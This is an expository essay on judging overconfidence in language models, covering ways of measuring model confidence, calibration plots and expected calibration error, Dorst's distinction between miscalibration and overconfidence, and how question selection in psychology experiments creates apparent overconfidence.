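# Judging overconfidence in language models: perfect calibration or a rational but noisy estimator

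## Confidence, accuracy and the calibration diagonal

Calibration is the match between how confident an estimator is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Psychologists have studied the calibration of human judgment for more than sixty years, mostly by asking people general-knowledge questions and recording how sure they are of each answer. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. Confidence is usually higher than accuracy in both cases, and most of the literature calls this overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical gap, with mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across eleven models and six sets of questions.

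The nine-point gap between the models' 88% confidence and 79% accuracy shows a fault in their confidence only if three conditions hold. First, the 88% must be a sound measurement, and confidence can be measured in more than one way. Second, the evidence behind the answers must have warranted less than 88% confidence, since an estimator can weigh its evidence perfectly and still be wrong more often than it expected. Third, the 79% must be a fair guide to what that evidence warranted, which it may not be if the questions were unusually tricky. Even if all three hold, the cause could be random error in the confidence rather than a consistent bias toward high numbers.

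### Reading confidence from a model

Michael and colleagues measured confidence by asking the models for it. Their prompts told each model to reason through the question, give its best answer and add a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for the probability that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option, rescaled the numbers if they did not sum to 1, and used the chosen option's probability as the confidence. This is stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized" confidence. Measuring it requires only the model's output, so the method works on any commercial system, but the numbers are coarse because models, like people, tend to round to the nearest 5%.

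Researchers can also measure confidence from the model's token probabilities instead of the number it states. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and divide each by their sum. If A has probability 0.40 and the other three letters total 0.10, token confidence in A is 0.40/0.50, or 80%. For answers several words long, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low merely because of their length.

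Token confidence has a serious weakness when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the next letter is almost certain to be C, regardless of how likely C is to be right. Some providers also withhold token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get none from OpenAI's o3, and only those for the top five tokens from GPT-4o.

Whether a model appears overconfident also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took the answers of five open models on four datasets and measured each answer's probability after two different prompts. They kept the answers fixed, so accuracy did not change. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs with the bare question, and above it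 in all 20 with the original prompt. Comparing token confidence with accuracy also assumes that a token score is a probability of being correct, which it may not be.

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the model's output, and see how often the answers agree. If eight runs out of ten give the same answer, the confidence in it is 80%. These methods also combine. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one version that groups repeated answers, picks the commonest, and averages the confidence stated in that group. In another version, the model has just written "0." and is about to write the first digit of its confidence, and the researchers take an average over the ten digits that could follow:

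$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

With a probability of 0.7 on the digit 8 and 0.3 on the digit 9, this gives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.88. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use consistency across answers and four use stated confidence; sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internals. "The model's confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless one names the method, which for the 88% above is stated confidence.

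### The calibration plot

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the method researchers still use. They collect many probability judgments on questions with known answers and group them by confidence, for example everything from 60% to 69%. They then plot the share of right answers in each group against the group's mean confidence. With confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, a perfectly calibrated estimator's points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal are groups with confidence above accuracy.

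Here is an invented set of twenty answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | −20 points |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +20 points |
| All (mean 80%) | 20 | 15 | 75% | +5 points |

The bottom right cell is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. Michael and colleagues, following earlier work in psychology, call this number "overconfidence", and their nine points come from it.

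The other common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the distance from the diagonal in each group (or "bin"), ignores the sign, and averages the distances with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

In the table, that is (5/20) × 20 + (5/20) × 0 + (10/20) × 20 = 15 points, three times the confidence gap. The confidence gap is smaller because underconfidence in the 60% row partly offsets overconfidence in the 90% row.

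Suppose the one wrong answer in the 60% row had been right. Accuracy rises to 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the confidence gap falls to zero. But the 60% row is now 40 points from the diagonal, so ECE rises to 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 points. A set of answers can therefore have no gap and still be badly calibrated at almost every level. The gap can never be larger than the ECE in absolute size, and the two are equal only when no two bins lie on opposite sides of the diagonal. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in real results. On questions about life expectancy, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a mean confidence of 53.1% and a score of 54.5%, a gap of −1.4 points, but its ECE was 4.0 points.

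ECE doesn't show the direction of miscalibration, so a model whose confidence is always 10 points too high gets the same score as one whose confidence is always 10 points too low. Adams and Adams proposed a very similar measure, the "mean absolute discrepancy score", in 1961, and Lichtenstein and colleagues complained that none of the measures then in use could tell overconfidence from underconfidence. Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance pushes some bins above the diagonal and others below, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling. If each of the 20 answers in the table had exactly the chance of being right that its confidence implies, independently of the rest, ECE would still be about 11 points on average, so the 15 points in the table are only weak evidence of miscalibration.

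A model's ECE also depends on its accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if a model gives every answer the same confidence *q* and gets a share *a* of them right, all its answers land in one bin and the ECE is |*a* − *q*|. A model that is 100% confident in everything therefore has an ECE of 40 points if it gets 60% right and 10 points if it gets 90% right, even though it assigns confidence the same way in both cases. In 40 comparisons between paired models, they found that the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (correlation −0.67).

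### Half-range and full-range scales

What counts as high confidence depends on the question format. Lichtenstein and colleagues use the example of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. On the half-range scale, a person picks one of the two options and states a confidence from 50% to 100%. Someone with no idea should say 50%, because a blind guess between two options is right half the time. On the full-range scale, the experimenter supplies a statement, such as "absinthe is a precious stone", and the person gives the probability that it is true, from 0 to 100%. A response of 10% amounts to 90% confidence that the statement is false, and psychologists count it as correct when they compute accuracy if the statement is false.

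*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) stresses that the half-range scale restricts the confidence gap. Mean confidence must lie between 50% and 100%, so the gap cannot be negative on a set where half the answers or fewer are right, and it cannot be positive where all of them are right.

The floor on confidence is lower when there are more options. With four, it is 25%, because the most likely option must have a probability of at least a quarter. Researchers' prompts often let language models state any confidence from 0.0 to 1.0, but the floor still applies to a coherent estimator that picks the option it finds most likely. An estimator that states a confidence of 0.3 in its answer to a true-or-false question should have given the other answer.

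The full-range scale has a different problem because its confidence gap does not measure the same thing as the gap on the half-range scale. An estimator that gives 100% to statements its evidence makes 60% likely, and 0% to statements its evidence makes 40% likely, is far too extreme in both directions. But if it judges equal numbers of each and they are true at those rates, its mean response is 50%, half the statements are true, and the gap is zero. A positive gap on this scale can arise merely because the estimator accepts too many statements. In one question set in the 2026 study, the models judged supplied answers on this scale. Since 52% of those answers were correct, "accuracy" was 52% for every model, however well it told correct answers from incorrect ones.

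### What the evidence warrants

In the 1976 review, an assessor whose 80% judgments come true only 70% of the time *is* overconfident, by definition. The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects to that step. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, separates three quantities for any group of answers:

- C, the estimator's actual confidence, averaged over the group.
- R, the average confidence that would be rational given the estimator's evidence.
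- T, the proportion of the answers that are true.

A calibration plot compares C with T. When T is below C, the estimator is over-calibrated, which is an observation and carries no verdict. Overconfidence is a claim about C and R: the estimator is more confident than its evidence warrants. (On the full-range scale, "more confident" has to mean closer to 0 or 1.)

Miscalibration and overconfidence can each occur without the other. Dorst imagines a coin with a 60% bias toward heads that lands heads on only 30 of 100 tosses. Anyone who knew only the bias should have been 60% confident of heads each time, so C and R are both 0.6 while T is 0.3. That person was unlucky but had no reason to be less confident. A gambler who is 90% confident of heads on every toss of a coin known to be fair, and who happens to be right nine times out of ten, is calibrated but still overconfident.

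In the opening case, C is 0.88, T is 0.79, and R is unknown. For a language model, "evidence" most naturally means whatever its training and the prompt have supplied, and nobody can look up how much confidence that evidence warrants in a given answer. Calling a model overconfident assumes that such a number exists, which one might doubt, because the word means having more confidence than one should. Judging from T whether the model is overconfident therefore requires some reason to expect T to be close to R.

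*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three senses of "overconfidence" in psychology. A student overestimates if she thinks she got five quiz answers right when she got only three, overplaces if she expects the top score in the class and lands in the middle, and is overprecise if her 90% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile contain the true value less than half the time. Overestimation and overprecision cannot be separated in confidence about single answers, the subject here, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right.

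### Two candidate standards

The first standard is the diagonal itself, which requires confidence to match accuracy and counts any reliable departure against the estimator. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in a 1996 exchange, quoted by Dorst, that subjective probability judgments "should be calibrated". Michael and colleagues apply this standard to language models because a user who reads "80%" needs answers given at 80% to be right 80% of the time. The confidence gap and ECE both measure distance from the diagonal. By this standard, the models in the opening case are nine points overconfident, and the remaining task is to find out why.

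The second standard is the calibration curve expected from a rational estimator on the same test, which may not be the diagonal. Dorst proposes to model how the experimenters built the test, simulate an estimator whose confidence is rational, and compare the observed curve with the simulated one. In the "perfection" version of the simulation, confidence always equals rational confidence. In the "noise" version, it equals rational confidence plus a random error that averages out over many judgments, so the estimator can be far off on any single answer without being consistently overconfident or underconfident. Only the distance between the observed and simulated curves counts as evidence of a fault. By this standard, we can't tell whether a nine-point gap is large, small or exactly as expected without working out the gap a rational estimator would have shown on those questions.

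## When rational confidence should match accuracy

Dorst uses the term "right-and-rational inference" for inferring overconfidence from over-calibration (accuracy T below confidence C). This inference treats T as a guide to rational confidence R, though Dorst knew of no study that represented R as a separate quantity. Dorst roughly holds that an observer can rely on T as long as they know nothing relevant that the estimator didn't know. An observer who has learned the test results often no longer meets this condition.

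### What a coherent estimator expects of itself

An estimator is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Every coherent estimator must expect itself to be calibrated. Take *n* answers, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, each with 80% confidence, and let 1ᵢ equal 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimator's own expectation for the share of right answers is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E[1_i] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(g_i) = 0.8$$

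This holds however the answers are related, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. But the estimator should be confident that the share will be close to 80% only if it also treats the answers as independent. With 50 independent answers, the share falls between 70% and 90% about 95% of the time. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a person who gets no feedback expects to be well calibrated on a set of exchangeable events (events whose order carries no information) if and only if they view all the events as independent.

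Forecasters who do get feedback need no such assumption. A. P. Dawid proved the classic theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Each day a forecaster gives a probability for some event on the next day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. Someone then selects a set of days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew before each outcome. As the number of selected days grows, the difference between the average forecast and the share of days on which the event happened goes to zero, with probability one according to the forecaster's own probabilities. This happens because each forecast equals the expected outcome given everything known so far, so the errors have no predictable direction and average out.

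Dawid found it troubling that coherent forecasters can't recognize their own miscalibration. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and for years the maximum is above it on 80% of days. The sensible conclusion is that the forecasts are too low. But a coherent forecaster has to call the long run a coincidence, because their own probabilities make each day an independent fair coin toss. Dawid doubted that forecasters could avoid this problem by taking their track record into account in any coherent set of probabilities, and Oakes (1985) proved that they can't.

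A coherent estimator's confidence in its own accuracy gives an outside observer very little reason to trust it. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, imagined someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent and must expect a perfect record, but nobody else has to expect one.

### Rational people who are miscalibrated

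Dorst gives several cases in which someone is rational and still miscalibrated. Georgie is wrong about most of her geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. She is over-calibrated, but she had no reason to distrust the book, so she is misinformed without being irrational. The coin with a 60% bias that landed heads on only 30 of 100 tosses is another case. (A run that bad has a chance of about one in a billion, so outside a thought experiment one would doubt the bias before blaming luck.)

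In other cases, we can tell in advance that rational confidence will not match accuracy. Suppose an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone is about to draw one at random and toss it ten times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss. But the tosses will land all heads or all tails, so the share of heads will be either 40 points above that confidence or 60 points below it.

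On almost any test, even a perfectly rational person is badly over-calibrated on the questions they got wrong, because they were at least 50% confident in each answer and none was right. Dawid's theorem excludes such sets because it requires days to be picked without regard to the outcome. In the comments on the 2023 essay *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, Dorst explained how to build such a test for any estimator that doesn't know everything, by collecting the false claims in which it is more than 50% confident. The estimator's accuracy on that test will be zero. It therefore makes little sense to call an estimator calibrated or miscalibrated without naming the set of questions.

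### Deference and Independence

Dorst accepts that most of these cases are contrived, and that rational opinions do in some sense tend to be right. Dorst uses a parable to work out what that sense is. Magic Mary owned many coins with different biases, and the markings on each coin revealed its bias to anyone who could read them. For every toss, she kept a stone tablet with a drawing of the coin's markings on one side and the result on the other. Mary and the coins are long gone, and nobody has been able to read the markings, but Bianca now claims that she can.

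We can test Bianca even if we can't read the markings ourselves. We draw tablets at random from a representative archive, show her only the drawings, and record each guess and her confidence in it. If 79% of the guesses she makes with 80% confidence are right, that is evidence that she can read the coins, since coins with an 80% bias would produce about that result, whereas if only 60% are right, that is evidence that she can't.

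In a calibration study, the rational confidence in each answer corresponds to the coin's bias, and the question is whether the estimator can "read" it. Bianca's test works because of two facts about coins, and a calibration study needs the equivalent of both. Let R be the average rational confidence across all the answers that the estimator gave 80% confidence.

**Deference**: an observer who learned that R equals *x* should be *x* confident in each of those answers.

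$$P(g_i \mid R = x) = x$$

**Independence** means that once the observer knows R, learning whether some of the answers were right should not change the observer's confidence in the others.

$$P(g_i \mid R = x,\ \text{results of other answers}) = P(g_i \mid R = x)$$

Deference is reasonable when the estimator knows everything the observer knows and more, just as it is reasonable to adopt a forecaster's probability of rain. It fails for Georgie because we know about the textbook and she doesn't. It also fails for the unlucky coin and the set of wrong answers, because we have seen the results. In the urn case, we know nothing that the estimator doesn't, so Deference holds, but Independence fails because one toss reveals all the others.

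Dorst's Independence condition applies only once R is known. If most of someone's 80% answers turn out wrong, an observer should trust the rest less, because R is probably lower than 80%. The condition allows this kind of learning but excludes any other link between the answers. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that a person unsure of their own calibration will never see any two events as independent, presumably for a similar reason.

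When both conditions hold, an observer should expect T to be close to R. A low T is then evidence of a low R, and so of overconfidence. Both conditions describe what the observer should believe, so the same calibration curve can be evidence of overconfidence for one observer and not for another. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* similarly suggests, about expert advice, that no useful definition of calibration can leave out the decision maker.

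### Fifty answers at 80% confidence

Dorst works through an example with 50 answers, all at 80% confidence. Before seeing the results, the observer considers 40 values of R equally likely, from 60% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. Dorst counts the estimator as substantially overconfident if R is below 75%. That covers 15 of the 40 values, so the observer starts out 37.5% confident that the estimator is substantially overconfident.

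Then 35 of the 50 answers, or 70%, turn out to be right. With Deference and Independence, the answers behave like 50 tosses of a coin with bias R, and Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R = t \mid 35 \text{ of } 50 \text{ right}) \propto P(R = t)\; t^{35}(1-t)^{15}$$

The chance of getting exactly 35 right is about 12% if R is 70% and about 3% if R is 80%. When the observer adds up the probabilities for all the values of R below 75%, their belief in substantial overconfidence rises to 78%.

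Now suppose the observer has also learned something that lowers the expected accuracy by ten points for every value of R, without making any value of R more or less likely. Dorst doesn't specify what, but hearing that the questions were tricky might have this effect. The calculation is the same, except that *t* − 0.10 replaces *t* everywhere on the right of the formula but in the prior. A rational estimator would now be expected to get 70% right, which matches the observed result.

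| Average rational confidence in the 80% answers | Before the results | After 35 of 50 right | After 35 of 50 right, expected accuracy ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% (substantially overconfident) | 37.5% | 78% | 22% |
| 75% to 85% (approximately rational) | 27.5% | 22% | 61% |
| Above 85% (underconfident) | 35% | under 1% | 16% |

The same score raises the observer's probability of overconfidence in one calculation and lowers it in the other. Collecting more answers widens the gap. With 350 right out of 500, the formula gives a 99% probability of substantial overconfidence without the ten-point reduction and about 0.5% with it. Tests of language models often have hundreds or thousands of questions, so the judgment of a model can depend almost entirely on whether such a reduction is justified.

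### Whether accuracy is evidence about rationality

Dorst's main candidate for information of this kind is accuracy over the whole test, not just among the 80% answers. Anyone who scores the test learns it, but the person who took the test didn't know it when answering. In the extreme case, an observer who learns that every answer was wrong should expect none of the 80% answers to be right, even if 80% was the rational confidence in each of them. A score that is merely disappointing should also lower the observer's expectation, but by less. On the half-range scale, Dorst takes the midpoint, 75%, as a reasonable guess at the expected score, so a score well below that counts as surprisingly low.

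The argument also assumes that low accuracy is not itself a sign of overconfidence, since it would otherwise be no excuse. Dorst defends this assumption on the grounds that accuracy depends on which option a person picks, not on how sure they are once they have picked it. In the data, people are more accurate on average when they are more confident, so all the serious hypotheses about human confidence assume that rational confidence rises with actual confidence. If so, someone who thinks Phoenix is probably larger than Denver will usually have evidence that favors Phoenix, even if they are far too sure of it. An overconfident person and a rational one with the same evidence would therefore pick mostly the same answers and get about the same score.

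This is plausible for accuracy alone, but a calibration study also reports mean confidence, and the two numbers together are evidence. If Deference and Independence hold for all the answers on a test, accuracy should be close to average rational confidence. An observer who sees 60% accuracy and 80% mean confidence then has the same reason to suspect overconfidence as we had to doubt Bianca. The observer can drop this suspicion only if they were already sure that rational confidence would average well above 60%, or if something could have made many of the answers wrong at once.

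On a long test, bad luck on separate questions can explain only a small gap between confidence and accuracy. Michael and colleagues used 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions. If the rational confidence were 80% on each and the questions were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy would be only 0.8 percentage points. A large gap on such a test can be excused only by a common cause, such as training data that were misleading about a whole subject, or questions that someone picked for their difficulty. Dorst suspects a common cause in a study of city populations, since a person who is wrong about some cities is more likely to be wrong about others.

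Random error is a smaller problem for the premise. Noise sometimes makes an estimator choose the option that is less likely given its evidence. Each such error lowers expected accuracy, so the errors can't cancel out in the average over many people, although Dorst expects them to. Suppose rational confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the estimator's confidence in the better option contains noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. If it switches to the other option whenever its confidence drops below 50%, accuracy falls from 75% to about 71%. Low accuracy is therefore some evidence of noise, though not of bias.

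Low accuracy also doesn't excuse overconfidence if the estimator had information showing that the question was hard. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. When the margin was one year, mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability, calculated from US life tables, was 9.6%. The narrow margin made the task hard, and the models had that information because the margin was part of the question.

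### Objections to rational confidence

Deference assumes that an observer should adopt whatever confidence is rational for the estimator. Philosophers disagree about this. Some think rationality is permissive, meaning two people can respond differently to the same evidence and both be rational. One juror might reasonably be 80% confident of guilt while another, more cautious by temperament, is 65% confident. If so, the fact that 80% is rational for the first juror gives the second no reason to be 80% confident. A poor calibration score might then show only that the estimator's standards differ from the observer's. Dorst leaves it open whether someone who holds this view can justify the right-and-rational inference even in the simplest cases.

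A related objection is that it can be rational to be unsure what is rational. Suppose 80% is the rational confidence in some answer, but a rational person in that position would suspect that 80% is too high. An observer who learns that 80% is rational knows something the rational person doesn't, so may have reason to choose a different number. Dorst thinks a weaker principle still holds, which would justify pooling all the answers given at least 60% confidence and checking that at least 60% of them are true. Other accounts of this kind of uncertainty allow Deference to fail by any amount.

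One could also deny that the evidence fixes R. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that rational belief need not be proportioned to the evidence, because that demand conflicts with norms on how beliefs should change over time. If Schwarz is right, the confidence that the evidence supports can differ from the confidence that is rational, and we'd have to decide which one a calibration test is meant to reveal. Subjectivists about probability go further. As Lichtenstein and colleagues explain the view, a probability expresses a degree of belief, and there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. Dorst replies that subjectivists still need R, because they let people choose their starting probabilities freely but require them to respond to the evidence in a particular way, which people can fail to do.

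### Rational confidence in a language model

These objections are harder to answer for a language model, because it is not clear that a model has beliefs. In the essay on ChatGPT, Dorst tested GPT-4 on 34 pairs of American cities, deliberately choosing pairs with similar populations. GPT-4 picked the larger city in 18 pairs (52.9%), with a mean confidence of 73.3%. The commenters mainly objected that the model predicts what a human would write, so its stated confidence may be evidence only about the people in its training data.

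In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) partly agree with this. They distinguish irrational things from arational ones, such as a toaster, to which no standard of rationality applies. A model trained only to continue text is in a similar position, since its internal states serve their function if they predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the function of tracking the truth. This would apply to the chat models in ordinary use. However, Hofweber and colleagues argue only that such models should be coherent, and leave aside the standards for responding to evidence, which would determine R.

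Even C is uncertain. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but think the evidence is inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual measurements would reveal these degrees of confidence. A stated confidence is one random draw from the several numbers the model might have produced. The agreement between repeated answers depends on the temperature, a user-chosen setting that controls how varied the output is, so a user could change the model's apparent confidence without changing the model. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that the models of the time did not represent probabilities coherently, so the proof that an estimator must expect itself to be calibrated doesn't apply to such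 models.

A possible stand-in for R is the best confidence attainable from the model's own information. Michael and colleagues have something close to this in mind when they ask for the probability that a model is correct "conditional on its own limitations and vulnerability to error". To make it precise, fix a domain of questions and let *s* be the internal state of the model when it gives an answer. The stand-in is

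$$R^*(s) = P(\text{answer right} \mid s)$$

where the probability is the share of right answers among all the answers in the domain that the model gives in that state. It requires no view about whether the model believes anything. In practice no two states are identical, so researchers would have to estimate it by training a second, smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the internal state whether an answer is right. Keeling and Street cite experiments in which probes predicted better than chance whether a statement was true from a model's internal activity as it processed the statement. Models do, then, contain some usable information about truth. A better probe might always find more, so any estimate of how well a model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones is a minimum.

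The stand-in is more lenient than Dorst's R in one respect, because it takes the model's internal state as given. If the training data contained the answer but the model failed to use it on the question, the stand-in treats the answer as unavailable. It is also stricter in another respect, because the probe learns from questions with known answers. If a model was trained on outdated textbooks, as Georgie was, the probe will assign low confidence to its geography answers, even though the model had no way to work out that they were unreliable.

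Dorst would not call Georgie overconfident, but the strict reading seems fair for software, since its developers can check its answers and retrain it. Dawid made a similar distinction in 1982 between an individual forecaster, who can't recalibrate without becoming incoherent, and a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which avoids this dilemma because its users trust it only provisionally and will modify or discard it when its predictions fail.

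The average of the stand-in, R*, over all the answers in the domain equals the model's accuracy there, because averaging a conditional probability gives the overall probability. So if mean confidence is well above accuracy on a large random sample from the domain, the model's confidence was too high on average by this standard, and no further argument about Deference is needed. If the questions were picked in some other way, accuracy can fall below the average of R*, by an amount that depends on how they were picked.

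## How the choice of questions creates apparent overconfidence

Researchers in the early calibration studies usually picked questions that seemed suitable for a test of knowledge, rather than drawing them at random, and surprising facts make better test questions than obvious ones. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong (the answer is Rome), and a quiz is much more likely to include it than a comparison of Berlin and Rome. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that people's confidence is about right for the world they know, and that people look overconfident because researchers use too many questions like the one about New York and Rome. Peter Juslin independently developed a similar theory, and psychologists call both "ecological".

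The debate concerns two ways of choosing test questions. A representative set is a random draw from a defined domain, such as all pairs of German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. A selected set is chosen in any other way.

### Confidence from a single cue

According to the theory of probabilistic mental models, a person asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first tries to answer from memory. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has under 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 will answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence.

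If memory doesn't settle which city is larger, the person thinks of the two as members of a wider domain, here German cities, and looks for a cue, another fact that tends to go with size. One cue is whether a city has a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked every pair of large West German cities in which one had a team in the 1988–89 season and the other didn't. The city with the team was larger in 91% of the pairs, so the cue's validity in this domain is 91%. The theory assumes that people learn such validities from experience, without deliberately counting.

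The person tries cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that favors one of the cities. That cue determines both the answer and the confidence, so a person relying on the soccer cue chooses the city with the team and is 91% confident. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so for this pair the person would need a weaker cue, such as Bonn's status as the capital at the time. If no cue helps, the person guesses and reports 50% confidence.

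Suppose a cue has a validity of 80% and applies to 1,000 pairs of cities in the domain. It gives the right answer for 800 pairs and the wrong answer for 200. A person who has learned the validity correctly is 80% confident every time, and about 80% of their answers will be right on a random sample of these pairs. But suppose a researcher who likes surprising questions picks 60 pairs for which the cue is right and 40 for which it is wrong. Accuracy on this test is 60%. Confidence is still 80%, because the cue looks the same in both kinds of pair, so the confidence gap is 20 points.

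In general, if the validity is *v* and the researcher is *k* times as likely to pick a pair that the cue gets wrong as one that it gets right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{v}{v + k(1-v)}$$

In the example, *k* is 20% divided by 7.5%, or about 2.7. With *k* = 1, the question set is representative and accuracy is 80%. With *k* = 0.5, which favors unsurprising pairs, accuracy rises to 89%, so the same person looks underconfident.

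In Dorst's terms, actual and rational confidence are both 80% here, and only the share of true answers has dropped. But the example assumes that the person doesn't know how the researcher picked the pairs. Someone who knew the cue would fail on four questions in ten should be only 60% confident.

### Cities and general knowledge

To test the theory on questions that nobody had hand-picked, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They rated their confidence from 50% to 100% after each answer, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many of the 50 they had got right.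 A second experiment used 97 new students, a new random sample of 21 cities (210 pairs), and the same general-knowledge questions.

| Experiment and question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | Estimated minus actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge (selected) | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 points | −2.4 points |
| First, cities (representative) | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points | −18.5 points |
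| Second, general knowledge (selected) | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 points | −4.2 points |
| Second, cities (representative) | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 points | −11.8 points |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was large on the general-knowledge questions and close to zero on the questions about cities. In the first experiment, when students were 100% confident, 72.4% of their general-knowledge answers were right, compared with 90.8% of their answers about cities. The usual remedies for overconfidence had much less effect than the choice of questions. Warning half the students about overconfidence made no detectable difference, and offering half of them a chance at a prize for the best performance slightly raised their confidence.

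Gigerenzer and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence about cities had been eliminated is a little too strong. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were still overconfident on the city questions. Among the students who could state any confidence from 0 to 100%, the gap on these questions was 3.7 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is unlikely to be chance. In the first experiment, the students were underconfident when they gave low numbers and overconfident when they gave high ones, and these errors largely cancelled out, leaving an overall gap near zero.

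City questions and general-knowledge questions also differ in subject. To check whether this mattered, the researchers took 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, measured by how many students had answered each one correctly. On this subset the students looked just as overconfident as on general knowledge, so the subject wasn't responsible. But the check supports the theory less than it seems to, because, as noted earlier, choosing questions by an estimator's own mistakes will make it look overconfident.

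### Confidence in each answer and in the total

On general knowledge, the students were far too confident in their individual answers but estimated their total score almost correctly (last column of the table). On cities, their confidence in individual answers was about right, yet they greatly underestimated their total score.

The theory predicts this because people draw on different experience when they judge a single answer and when they estimate their total score. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare the students to a wine taster whose friend sometimes pours an atypical bottle. The taster can be confident about each wine's origin based on its taste, yet expect a lower score overall because of the friend's habits. If the friend switches to random bottles without saying so, the taster's confidence in each answer will be about right, but the estimate of the total will be too low. The students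 presumably knew from past tests that such questions tend to be tricky, but used this knowledge only when they estimated their totals.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, used these results in a more radical argument. Frequentists hold that probability applies only to long-run frequencies, so on their view confidence in a single answer cannot be meaningfully compared with the share of right answers. When the researchers compared the students' estimates of their total right answers on the general-knowledge questions with the actual totals, the "overconfidence bias" disappeared.

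This defense leaves the students' two judgments inconsistent. A coherent estimator's expected share of right answers has to equal its mean confidence, as the previous section showed, but the students were 67% confident on average and expected to get only about half the answers right. They had received no feedback between the two judgments, so most of what they knew about tests when they estimated their totals was already available when they answered. In the second experiment, the discrepancy remained even though the researchers told the students that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be right. Afterwards, 67 students estimated that some of their 100% answers were wrong. Most of them explained that they had been certain of each answer but knew that a few would turn out wrong, without knowing which.

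If the students' experience of tests counts as part of their evidence, that evidence warranted less than 67% confidence, so some of the gap on general knowledge may be overconfidence in Dorst's sense.

### Whether representative questions are merely easier

The city questions were also much easier. In the first experiment, people answered 72% of them correctly, compared with 53% of the general knowledge questions. Psychologists already knew that people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Griffin and Tversky (1992) argued that this effect alone could explain the difference between the two sets.

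They also ran their own test, asking people to compare randomly drawn pairs of US states on population, voting rates and education levels. People were overconfident on all three. On population, mean confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. Accuracy was 51% on voting rates and 49% on education levels, no better than guessing.

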